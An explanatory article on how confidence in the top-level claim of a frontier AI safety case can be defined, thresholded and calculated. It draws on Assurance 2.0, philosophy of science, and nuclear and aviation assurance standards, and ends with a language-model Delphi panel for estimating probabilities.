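# Confidence levels in top-level safety claims and the decision to gather more evidence before deployment

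## What it means to be confident in a safety claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases in nuclear power, aviation and other industries where failures can kill people. More recently, AI developers, governments and researchers have become interested in using them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The argument supports one main statement, the top-level claim, such as "deploying this AI system does not pose unacceptable risk". The claim is either true or false, but the people deciding on deployment can only be more or less confident in it. Some safety engineers propose expressing that confidence as a probability, which the developer could use to decide whether to do more assurance work (testing, analysis, review and argument) before release.

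### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance used to mean following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not push developers to examine the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe. The argument has to be about the outcome, so a list of tests run or standards met is not enough by itself. Usually the developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides.

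The argument has the shape of a tree. The developer breaks the top-level claim into narrower and narrower claims until evidence can directly support each of the narrowest ones, called leaf claims. Most steps also need a side-claim, a stated condition that must hold for the step to be valid. For example, a developer who argues that a system is safe because they have dealt with hazards A, B and C needs the side-claim that there are no other hazards.

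Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International have built a method around this structure, which they call Assurance 2.0. As Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) explain in *Assurance 2.0*, they want the narrower claims and the side-claim together to guarantee the claim above them wherever possible, and not merely to make it likely:

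(side-claim AND subclaim 1 AND … AND subclaim n) implies the parent claim

If a step in a safety argument only suggests its conclusion, the step has a gap, and no one will examine that gap unless someone identifies it.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the tree. It may be evidence that a claim is false, an objection that the evidence is poor, or an objection that good evidence is irrelevant to the claim it is supposed to support.

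Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) built a small example with all of these parts in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a paper for Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce. They started from a published template for arguing that an AI system lacks the ability to do serious harm through cyberattacks. The top-level claim, "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", rests on two narrower claims: that the system would not make attackers better at conventional cyberattacks, and that it poses no risk of novel ones. Nobody can test a model for types of attack that nobody has thought of yet, so the argument about novel attacks relies on watching for them after release and withdrawing the system in time.

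The fragment that Barrett and colleagues analyse is about "in time". Its main claim is that it takes at most 7 days to detect a new type of attack and take the AI system offline. Beneath it stand three leaf claims and a side-claim:

- **Detection:** incident monitoring picks up every novel cyberattack within 1 day.
- **Revision:** the developer updates the safety case within 5 days of detection.
- **Removal:** the system goes offline within 1 day of the top-level claim becoming false.
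- **Side-claim:** these activities follow one another without any delay in between.

Each leaf claim has its own evidence and a side-claim about that evidence. For the claim about removal, the evidence is a successful test of an emergency shutdown protocol, and the side-claim is that the test resembled real conditions. That makes seven things to judge: three links from evidence to claim, three side-claims about the evidence, and the side-claim about delays.

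One defeater, against detection, is historical evidence that novel attacks made without AI went unnoticed for many weeks. The other, against removal, is evidence that people under pressure to keep a system online do not follow the shutdown protocol. All of this is hypothetical, and Barrett and colleagues do not present it as a strong argument.

Another defeater is easy to find in a neighbouring branch of the same case. The argument there is that 7 days is soon enough, because no past novel attack caused losses above $1 billion in the 7 days after its detection. But the 7 days in the timing claim include the time before detection. The historical claim, as worded, covers only losses after detection, so an attack that did its damage before anyone noticed it would not count against it.

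### What the confidence figure measures

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) defines confidence in a claim X as an assessor's subjective estimate of the probability that X is true, written P(X). Doubt is 1 − P(X). Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to reach the estimate by rational methods and preferably by consensus, but it is still a judgement rather than a measurement.

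Barrett and colleagues at one point define confidence slightly differently, with 0 meaning there is no chance that the argument adequately supports the claim. This differs from confidence in the claim itself, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. If the records of the shutdown test turned out to be forged, the argument for removal would fail, but the developer might still be willing to pull the system. A deployment decision should depend on belief in the claim itself, because people are harmed when the system is unsafe.

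A single probability does not show how much evidence it is based on. An assessor might say 0.5 after seeing strong evidence on both sides, or after seeing no evidence at all. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) distinguishes these cases by recording belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately. The distinction matters when deciding whether to gather more evidence, because an assessor who has seen none probably has much more to learn from the next test.

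People easily mistake several other quantities for confidence, including the level of risk stated in the claim. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a probability of at least 10⁻⁷ per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. An assessor could be 60% or 99% confident that a system's risk is below that same threshold.

Barrett and colleagues explain this with the example of a weather forecaster who predicts that tomorrow will be sunny all day. Such forecasts have been wrong 1 time in 20. If that rate holds, the forecaster can add "and I am 95% confident". The forecast corresponds to the safety claim, and the 95% to the confidence in it.

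The analogy keeps the two apart well enough, but it is misleading about where the 95% comes from. A forecaster finds out every evening whether the forecast was right, whereas an AI developer releases a handful of models, no two alike, and may never learn whether "the risk is acceptable" was true. A year without a disaster is the likely result whether the system had a 1% or a 10% chance of causing one. Assessors therefore have no track record from which to read the figure and have to build it from the parts of the particular argument. The analogy would also be closer if the forecast were "a 30% chance of rain", because a single dry day wouldn't show whether that forecast was right.

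Statistical confidence levels cause a different confusion because they use the same word and often the same number. A developer might run a series of tests and conclude "95% confidence that reliability is better than x". In the usual statistical reading, the 95% describes the test procedure, meaning that if reliability were worse than x, results this good would turn up at most 5% of the time. Whether to believe the claim also depends on how closely the tests resembled real use, whether the tested software is the software that will run, and whether the testers could tell a right output from a wrong one.

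Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a checking tool that its makers had validated only against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, that validation gives no support for the new ones. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it redundant to attach a further probability to a claim that already contains a confidence level. That seems right only if the confidence level already allows for doubts like the one about the tool, and a level computed from test results alone does not.

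The amount of work done to support a safety claim also does not measure confidence in it. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes a scheme that reports confidence as the number of defeaters (reasons for doubt) resolved out of all those identified, such as 18 out of 20. The scheme does not define how much confidence each resolution adds. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) point out in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that a developer can also raise the count with trivial variations on the same doubt. They compare defeaters to hazards, because people do not judge a hazard analysis by the number of hazards it finds.

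Even honest, substantial work may leave belief about where it was. If an assessor was 90% confident before a test campaign and is 91% confident after it, the figure is high but the tests contributed almost nothing to it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore look at the change as well as the result. One of their measures, due to the economist John Maynard Keynes, is

log [ P(claim given evidence) / P(claim) ]

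With base-10 logarithms, a move from 90% to 91% scores about 0.005 and a move from 50% to 90% scores 0.26. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call even the larger score "rather lukewarm" in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*.

### Inside the claim, outside it, or by way of a standard

A developer can choose where to put a probability in a safety case. In an internal assessment, the probability is part of the claim. In some nuclear safety cases, for example, the top-level claim gives a probability that the system fails when called upon, and the evidence and reasoning are probabilistic at every level. The cyber fragment could take this form if its main claim read "the chance that the system is still online 7 days after a novel attack is below 1%".

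In an external assessment, the claim itself is unconditional ("the system goes offline within 7 days"), and assessors separately assign a probability that it is true. Bloomfield and Rushby think this can be combined with putting probabilities in the claim itself. The claim could cover chance events in the world, such as how many sensors fail on a mission, while the assessors' separate probability covers doubts about whether the evidence is conclusive.

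Barrett and colleagues add indirect assessment, in which the developer shows compliance with a standard and the standard supplies the probability. Car makers have ISO 26262 for electronics and aircraft makers have DO-178C for software. Both standards require more rigour when the risk is higher, so engineers who follow them don't need to decide for themselves how much is enough. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI, so its developers have to make that decision themselves.

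The choice of claim also affects the confidence that a developer can have in it. Barrett and colleagues write the belief that a deployed system will be safe as

P(deployed system is safe) = f(P_c, P_conf)

where P_c is the probability of safety that the claim asserts and P_conf is confidence in the argument for it. A developer can make a strong claim, "the deployed system does not pose any cyber risk", and accept lower confidence. Or it can make a weaker one, "the probability of cyber-misuse harm above $X billion is no more than Z%", and hold it more firmly.

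Barrett and colleagues leave the function f open. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a formula, drawn from guidance for nuclear plants, that can fill the gap if one works with risk instead of safety:

R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_not-ok

Here P_ok is the probability that the argument is correct, R_ok is the risk if it is, and R_not-ok is the risk if it is not.

An assessor's confidence in a safety claim depends on how strong the claim is. Suppose an assessor has read all the evidence and believes there is an 80% chance that the yearly risk of a billion-dollar cyber loss is zero, a 15% chance that it is 0.5%, and a 5% chance that it is 10%. The assessor would then have 80% confidence in the claim that there is "no risk" and 95% confidence in the weaker claim that there is "a risk of no more than 1%". The overall risk is 0.15 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.58%, whichever of these the developer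 uses as the top-level claim.

Rewording the claim raised confidence by 15 percentage points without making anyone safer. A confidence figure therefore means little without the exact claim it refers to, and a developer required to reach a certain figure can do so by claiming less. Most of the 0.58% comes from the 5% case in which both claims are false.

Weaker claims are still acceptable and may well be more honest. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting the probability inside the claim whenever the top-level claim needs a number. Barrett and colleagues support this on the grounds that an external calculation treats all arguments alike, whereas engineers who have a number in the claim look for changes to their particular system or argument that would achieve it.

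### The order of work in Assurance 2.0

In Assurance 2.0, assessors start with the logic of the argument and assign a probability last. They check that the argument tree is coherent, that every branch ends in evidence or an explicitly stated assumption, and that each step establishes the claim above it. They also judge whether the evidence has enough weight to treat each leaf claim as true. An argument that passes these checks is "sound", which is a yes-or-no verdict.

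While a defeater is unresolved, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above that one, including the top-level claim. The developers may refute the defeater. If it is correct, they have to change the argument or the system, unless they judge the flaw insignificant and accept it as a residual doubt.

Assessors then need to weigh how likely they are to be wrong in dismissing the residual doubts and how bad the consequences could be. Bloomfield and Rushby do not accept any single doubt whose risk is above the threshold for concern. They allow minor doubts if there are few enough. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable, but a hundred would not.

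The assessors attach probabilities only after checking that the argument is sound. They need probabilities because soundness has no degrees. If a developer tests software less thoroughly and lowers the bar for evidence to match, the argument can remain sound, but everyone should be slightly less confident in its conclusion. Probability comes last because Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that earlier methods failed by using one number both to detect faulty logic and to express strength of belief.

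The cyber fragment does not pass these stages easily. Barrett and colleagues think the defeater against detection would quite likely stand, since attackers try to stay hidden and have sometimes succeeded for long periods. If that doubt is serious and nobody can remove it, the case has failed and there is no probability to calculate. To continue, they assume that the doubt is minor and concerns only the speed of detection, and every probability they calculate for the fragment depends on this assumption. Even then, somebody has to estimate the likelihood and harm of attacks that nobody has yet imagined, which they admit may not be possible.

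According to Rushby, Arcadia Impact has since applied the method in an external review of Google DeepMind's 2024 investigation into whether its language models had dangerous capabilities.

### The proposal

Barrett and colleagues propose that a graduated level of confidence in the top-level claim can help show whether more assurance work is necessary. The more harm a system could do, the more confidence is required. If a system could do only modest harm, an engineer can stop once the argument reaches a modest level of confidence. Barrett and colleagues concede that for the most dangerous systems, it may be clear anyway that the developer should do everything possible, in which case the confidence level is of little help in deciding whether to do more.

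The proposal is therefore most useful for less dangerous models. Barrett and colleagues placed the frontier models of early 2025 in this group, noting that Anthropic rated current systems at level 2 on its five-level scale of safety criticality. By their reasoning, the figure is a less useful signal to stop when models are more dangerous.

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 lets developers stop when they are confident that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision". A confidence threshold is an additional test, and an argument with no open defeaters may still fall short of the required figure.

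A shortfall in confidence also does not show what kind of work would close it. If the defeater against removal is correct, and executives under pressure would keep the system online, repeating the shutdown test would not help. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving an independent authority oversight of the shutdown decision, which would change the system's operating conditions without adding evidence about the old ones.

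## How much confidence a deployment decision requires

Barrett and colleagues want more confidence from a developer whose system could do more harm. Philosophers of science were already arguing over the reasoning behind this in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, set out to show that scientists cannot keep ethics out of their work. The argument runs as follows:

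1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So anyone who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Rudner points out that we want high confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can accept less confidence that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. He also wonders what probability the Manhattan Project scientists required that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever framed the question that way.

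People have mostly objected to premise 1, because a scientist can study a hypothesis for years without accepting or rejecting it. This objection applies less to a developer, which must either release the system or withhold it. Premise 4 needs a qualification. Withholding a safe system is also a mistake, so the required confidence rises with the harm from a false safety claim only if the loss from withholding the system stays the same. Other fields also weigh two kinds of mistake against each other. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms so that they miss few heart attacks, while courts let some guilty people go so that they convict few innocent ones.

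Price (2023) applies the same reasoning to AI in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. Price offers this rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. It is crude because a plane crash kills at most a few hundred people and because nobody has said what the AI equivalent of one flight is.

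### Who should set the level

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. Take the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to a child and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so whether a scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, the answer will be wrong for one of them. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because then the monkey goes unvaccinated for no good reason. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist report a probability and let the doctor and the vet each make their own decision.

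Rudner had anticipated this. He argued that to report that the probability is p, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that it is p, which raises the same problem again. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his own view. He also admitted that his view presupposes a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable, and that it looks nothing like ordinary science, where physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation.

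The top-level claim in a safety case names a use and a setting, so it applies to one decision and mostly avoids the vaccine problem. The problem returns with lower-level claims, which can support several decisions. The claim that a system would not make attackers better at conventional cyberattacks, for example, might support a release to fifty vetted testers and a release to the public, where a mistake would do far more harm. An assessor who reports 97% confidence in that claim gives useful information for both decisions, while one who only marks it as true applies the same threshold to both, probably without stating it.

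Jeffrey's reply therefore does not refute premise 4. Someone still has to decide how much confidence is enough, but the board or regulator accountable for the deployment should make that decision, not the assessor.

This division of labour is not complete. Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but concludes in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise policy makers still have to make value judgements, for practical reasons. Choosing a confidence figure could involve such a judgement. If the board requires 99% and the assessor is wavering between 97% and 99.5%, the figure the assessor chooses determines whether the requirement is met. Reporting the whole range would return the decision to the board, at least when the assessor can say where the range ends.

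### A threshold from tolerable risk

If a board can say how much risk it will tolerate, it can work out the confidence it needs. Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for overall risk, with P for confidence in the safety argument, is

R = P × R_ok + (1 − P) × R_not-ok

R_ok is the risk if the argument is correct and R_not-ok is the risk if it is not. Call the most the board will tolerate R\*. Requiring R to be no greater than R\* and collecting the terms in P gives

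P × (R_not-ok − R_ok) ≥ R_not-ok − R\*

and therefore, as long as R_not-ok is greater than R_ok,

P ≥ (R_not-ok − R\*) / (R_not-ok − R_ok)

Suppose the risk in question is the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyber loss. If the argument is correct, the chance is 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the board will tolerate 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). If the chance would be 1 in 100 (10⁻²) with a faulty argument, the board needs confidence of at least

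(0.01 − 0.0001) / (0.01 − 0.000001) ≈ 0.990

or about 99.0%. Here is how the answer changes with R_not-ok:

| Yearly risk if the argument is wrong | Confidence required | Doubt allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | none | any amount |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.1% | 9.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

In the top row, the risk is within the limit even if the argument is worthless, so the formula gives a negative number and the board needs no confidence in the argument. But if the risk were 1 in 5,000 even with a correct argument, the formula would give a figure above 100%. No amount of assurance work could then justify release, and the developer would have to change the system or withhold it.

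Between these extremes, R_ok hardly matters. Even if a correct argument guaranteed zero risk, the board in the example would still need 99.0% confidence. The allowed doubt is roughly R\* divided by R_not-ok, so the required confidence depends mostly on how bad things would be if the argument failed. The developer probably knows less about R_not-ok than about the other numbers. R_not-ok has to average over the cases where a faulty argument still has a true conclusion as well as the disasters, so it is not the worst-case risk.

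A developer can lower the required confidence by limiting the damage that a faulty safety argument could do, for instance by releasing the system to fewer people. Cutting R_not-ok, the risk if the argument is faulty, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 allows about ten times as much doubt about the argument. This works only if the limit on damage doesn't depend on the same argument.

Very low risk limits require a level of confidence that is hard to believe. Buhl and colleagues used an illustrative limit of a 10⁻⁷ chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Even if the yearly risk were only 1 in 1,000 when the safety argument is faulty, and zero when it is correct, a board applying that limit would need 99.99% confidence in the argument.

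### A threshold from gains and losses

The calculation from tolerable risk leaves out the benefits of deploying the system. Jeffrey shows how to include them, using the example of someone deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. The skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and would enjoy skating as much as they would hate getting wet. The expected gain is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so the skater should try the ice.

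For a deployment, let B be the benefit of deploying if the safety claim is true and L the loss if it is false, both compared with not deploying. Deploying is worth it on average if

P × B − (1 − P) × L ≥ 0

which rearranges to

P ≥ L / (B + L)

The skater, with B equal to L, needs only 50% confidence. A developer that would gain $50 million if the claim is true and cause $5 billion in losses if it is false needs 99.0% confidence (5,000 / 5,050). If the possible loss is $50 billion, it needs 99.9%. But if the benefit also grows tenfold, to $500 million, the required confidence is again 99.0%. The required confidence depends only on the ratio of loss to benefit, so a board doesn't have to put a price on either if it can say how many times larger the loss would be.

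The required confidence depends heavily on whose losses the formula counts. Suppose the developer would pay only $500 million of the $5 billion, and the public would bear the rest. A developer that counts only its own losses would need 500 / 550, or 90.9%, confidence to release the same system. A regulator that counts everyone's losses would require at least 99.0%, assuming the public gains nothing from the release.

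The two thresholds can also differ. If the benefit is large enough, the formula for gains and losses permits almost any risk, whereas a limit on tolerable risk protects the people who would be harmed, however much others gain. A cautious board could require the higher of the two confidence levels. Neither formula includes the value of being able to test further before deciding.

Both formulas need a probability, and sometimes nobody can justify one. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule for such cases: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For a dangerous AI system, that would nearly always mean not deploying it. Jeffrey called the rule "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". He thought it made sense under some conditions, but that nobody had specified them.

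### When an expert will give only one number

Nuclear engineers have tried a more limited kind of pessimism. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) traces the problem to the licensing of the British reactor Sizewell B in the early 1990s. The software in the reactor's main protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because engineers could claim higher reliability for a simpler hardware backup, and the regulators accepted the software on that basis.

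At one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could claim 1 in 1,000 and treat that as certain. It was never clear how confident they had to be.

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out an answer. Suppose an expert will say only that there is a probability of 1 − x that the system's chance of failing is below y. The doubt is x, and the expert won't say anything about how bad the system might be if the claim is false. Bloomfield and colleagues assume the worst that fits this statement. If the claim is true, the chance of failure is only just below y. If it is false, the system fails every time. The chance of failure the next time someone needs the system is then at most

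(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

To guarantee a risk of at most 1 in 1,000 from a claim of 1 in 10,000, the expert needs x + 0.0001 ≤ 0.001, ignoring the tiny last term. The doubt x can therefore be at most 0.0009, which means about 99.91% confidence. This is the tolerable-risk formula with R_ok = 10⁻⁴, R\* = 10⁻³ and R_not-ok = 1.

Making a stronger claim barely reduces the confidence required. For a target of 1 in 1,000, an expert who claims that the software is perfect still needs 99.9% confidence, because the doubt alone must not exceed the target. For a target of 1 in 100,000, the expert would need more than 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would claim such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

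These extreme figures come from assuming that an expert who is wrong is completely wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a less extreme assumption for experts who are sure their estimate is off by no more than a factor of 100. In the example, the worst possible failure rate would then be 1 in 100, and the required confidence would fall from 99.91% to 90.9%. However, they think such a limit on the error is harder to defend.

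They also tried a smooth curve for the expert's beliefs that peaked at a failure chance of 0.003 and had a long tail towards higher values. With this curve, the average stays below 0.01 as long as the expert is at least about 67% confident that the true value is below 0.01. Real experts' beliefs may have longer tails. When Bloomfield and colleagues asked twelve experts about a safety system, three had strong doubts. The other nine were about 90% confident that the failure chance was below 0.01, yet the average implied by their answers was about 0.01, which is the limit.

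Bishop and colleagues concede that the worst-case bound is too conservative to be useful when it rests only on an expert's initial belief. The bound improves quickly after a few successful trials, because a system that always fails cannot pass one. Suppose an expert is initially 99% confident that the chance of failure is below 0.0005. Before any testing, the worst-case chance of failure is 0.0105. After 50 successful trials, it is 0.00057, provided the trials are typical of real use and the testers would have noticed any failure.

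### Tiny risks and flawed arguments

The same problem arises when scientists calculate that a catastrophe is almost impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument,

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

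Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we allow only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. The 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may itself be too low. One statistical model of biomedical publishing estimated that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if all journals got as much scrutiny as the top ones.

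At this point, making the calculated risk smaller is of little use. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the example would still leave an overall risk of about one in a million.

When a risk estimate is already close to zero, nearly any other value is higher, so a flaw in the estimate probably means that the true risk is higher. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that with ordinary probabilities, a flaw can just as well mean that the true risk is lower.

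Their best evidence comes from an older particle collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. An influential safety analysis used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk that it would turn the Earth into "strange matter" below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere is about 0.3%. The analysis did contain an error. It took the survival of the Earth and the stars as evidence of safety, but even in a universe where such disasters were common, any surviving observers would have seen the same thing. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers pointed this out. When they corrected for it, the estimated risk came out below 10⁻¹² per year, so the conclusion was apparently right even though the argument was unsound.

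The case therefore supports a high value for P(not-A), but it also suggests that P(X given not-A) can be small. Ord and colleagues leave the second value open, whereas the worst-case bound for software sets it to 1. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is about 1 in 1,000 if a flaw guarantees catastrophe and about 1 in a million if a flaw leads to catastrophe 1 time in 1,000. A small value seems reasonable for colliders, since most mistakes in a physics paper don't affect whether the Earth survives. It is harder to justify for a claim that an AI system would not help attackers, because people will try to exploit the system if the claim is false.

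A developer in this position would do better to find a second argument than to refine the first. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The Large Hadron Collider analysis took this approach, with three arguments: any tiny black holes would decay; any stable ones would probably keep their electric charge, which they would have to lose to be dangerous; and even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

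Taken too far, this reasoning might seem to prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. Price's more practical answer is to look at the expertise of the people raising the concern.

### How other industries grade assurance

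Aircraft, industrial and car engineers also do more assurance work when failures would be worse, but without calculating confidence in a top-level claim. According to Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, they usually study what could go wrong, write safety requirements to reduce the risk, give each requirement or component a level, and do the work that the standard lists for that level.

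For aircraft software, DO-178C has levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives the number of objectives that engineers have to meet at each of the four levels that matter for safety:

| Level | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 33 |
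| B | 69 | 21 |
| C | 62 | 8 |
| D | 26 | 5 |

The total number of objectives hardly changes between A and C, but the number that engineers must meet "with independence" falls by three quarters. For the most critical software, the industry mainly adds independent checking.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. The highest, level 4, corresponds to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. ISO 26262 grades parts of a car from A to D by how severe and likely the harm is and whether the driver could still control the car. In both standards, the level determines which methods engineers should use, and a method can be "recommended" at one level and "highly recommended" at another.

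Rushby sees a problem with all such schemes. If the full set of Level A objectives forms a sound argument, then dropping some of them for Level C may make the argument unsound. Rushby thinks it is acceptable to ask for less evidence for each claim, or to build a simpler argument. Engineers seem to build a simpler argument at Level D, where they skip the detailed low-level requirements and check the source code directly against the high-level ones.

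The levels set how much work to do, and only indirectly how confident anyone should be afterwards. Bishop and colleagues note that IEC 61508 attaches failure rates to its levels without specifying how confident engineers must be that a system meets them. Bloomfield and colleagues did find a requirement in the details for better than 70% confidence in data on hardware failures. That is barely above the 67% at which the average in their smooth-curve example went over the limit.

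After Sizewell B, a British study group discussed the principle of being "as confident as reasonably practicable" (ACARP). It would have accompanied the existing British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Nobody had formally adopted ACARP by 2011, although by then the nuclear regulator called for independent "confidence-building" checks in its principles.

The main reason to trust the levels anyway is their record. Rushby wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious aircraft incident to faulty software, although some had come from faulty requirements given to the software engineers. Aviation also increases exposure gradually. When regulators certify a new type of aircraft, they initially need confidence only in, say, the first six months of flights by a small fleet. If those go well, they have better evidence for the next six months and a larger fleet. Graydon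 is less impressed by the evidence for the levels themselves. For example, IEC 61508 lets engineers combine two independent systems at one level and count the result as the next level up, but Graydon knew of no evidence that this is valid everywhere engineers do it. There were also anecdotes of companies shopping around for lenient assessors.

AI developers have risk categories, but a category is useful as an assurance level only if somebody knows how much work is enough for it. The aviation industry learned how much is enough from decades of flights by fairly similar aircraft. An AI developer can also increase exposure gradually by releasing a model to a few users first, but a new model with new abilities may make much of the old record irrelevant. Assigning a level is also harder for AI, because engineers can work out the worst effect of a failed flight-control component from what the component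 does, while a general-purpose AI system has no single function to start from.

Somebody also needs the authority to enforce the required confidence level. Price wrote in 2023 that AI did not yet have institutions to judge experts' warnings of catastrophe. NASA had such institutions in 1986, but it still launched the space shuttle *Challenger* after engineers had warned that its seals could fail in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure risk of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

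## How confidence in the top-level claim is calculated

After a board sets the confidence it requires, say 99%, assessors have to work out how much confidence the safety case provides. Most methods start at the leaf claims, where evidence enters the argument, because other people could not easily check a single figure based on reading the whole case. The assessors put a probability on each leaf claim, use a rule to calculate confidence in the claim above, and repeat this until they reach the top-level claim. Engineers call this calculation propagation.

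### From evidence to a leaf claim

At a leaf, an assessor needs P(C | E), the probability that claim C is true given evidence E. This is sometimes easy to find. One leaf claim in the published cyber template is that the AI system did not score above an "apprentice" baseline in a set of hacking tests, and the evidence is the recorded result. The claim follows directly from the record, so Barrett and colleagues set the probability to 1.

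Most evidence needs more interpretation. Bloomfield and Rushby ask developers to separate a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". For the shutdown protocol, the measured claim might be that staff took the system offline within a day during a drill. The useful claim is that they would do so in a real emergency. Bloomfield and Rushby normally treat the measured claim as certain because it only describes the evidence. The assessor then estimates the probability that the useful claim is true, given the measured one.

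Bayes' theorem breaks this estimate into smaller judgements:

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / [P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not-C) × P(not-C)]

Suppose an assessor is 60% confident before the drill that the developer would act in time. The assessor thinks a developer that would act in time has a 95% chance of passing the drill, and one that wouldn't has a 50% chance, because drills are easier than emergencies. After a successful drill, the assessor's confidence rises to 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.20), or 74%.

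A second piece of evidence, E2, changes confidence by the ratio

P(C | E1 and E2) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1)

The ratio is large when E2 is unlikely overall but likely if the claim is true. Repeating the same drill would add little evidence, because staff who passed once will probably pass again whether or not their managers would give the order in a crisis. An unannounced drill at the busiest time of year would be better. If a developer that would act in time has a 90% chance of passing it and one that wouldn't has a 20% chance, a pass raises confidence in the claim from 74% to 93%.

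All these inputs are judgements too. The 50% in the example, for instance, is a guess about how managers behave.

### Language models as a panel of experts

Barrett and colleagues looked for a more repeatable way to make such guesses and borrowed one from forecasting. In the Delphi method, experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, and assigned each copy one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. The procedure has four steps:

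1. Each copy reads a description of a possible event and estimates its probability.
2. A program calculates the average and the spread of the answers. If the standard deviation is below 10 percentage points, the panel stops.
3. Otherwise, every copy sees the statistics and the other copies' answers and estimates again, for up to five rounds in all.
4. The final figure is a weighted average in which copies that changed their answers less between rounds count for more.

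To keep the answers varied, Barrett and colleagues set the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to a high value.

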